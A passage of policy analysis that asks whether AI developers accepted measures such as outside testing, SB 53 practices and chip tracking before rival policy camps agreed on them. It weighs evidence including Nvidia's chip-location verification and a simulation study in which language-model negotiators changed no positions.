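Companies mostly accepted the measures in the plans before plan writers agreed on them. Leading developers promised outside testing in July 2023 and asked Congress to protect the institute in October 2024, more than a year before three camps had called for a testing body. Anthropic said it and other developers already followed most of the practices in SB 53. Plan writers may have found these measures easy to agree on partly because companies had already accepted them.

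The reply needs a measure that rival plans agreed on before it was adopted, and chip tracking is the best candidate. Three camps had asked for it by July 2026, and on 30 November Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips were. But congressional hearings on the spy scandal were days away, and they are a more obvious reason for Nvidia's change.

It is also unclear how often argument changes the position of a company with a lot at stake. When Le and colleagues had language models play ten of the parties to the 2022 chip controls, the models made 270 attempts to persuade one another and none changed its position. Simulated companies are weak evidence about real ones, which can change position when the market or the law changes.

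Better evidence would be a company dropping its opposition to a measure after rival camps endorsed it, with no change in the measure's text or the company's circumstances. Anthropic's change of position on SB 1047 doesn't qualify, because Wiener had amended the bill to meet some of the company's objections.
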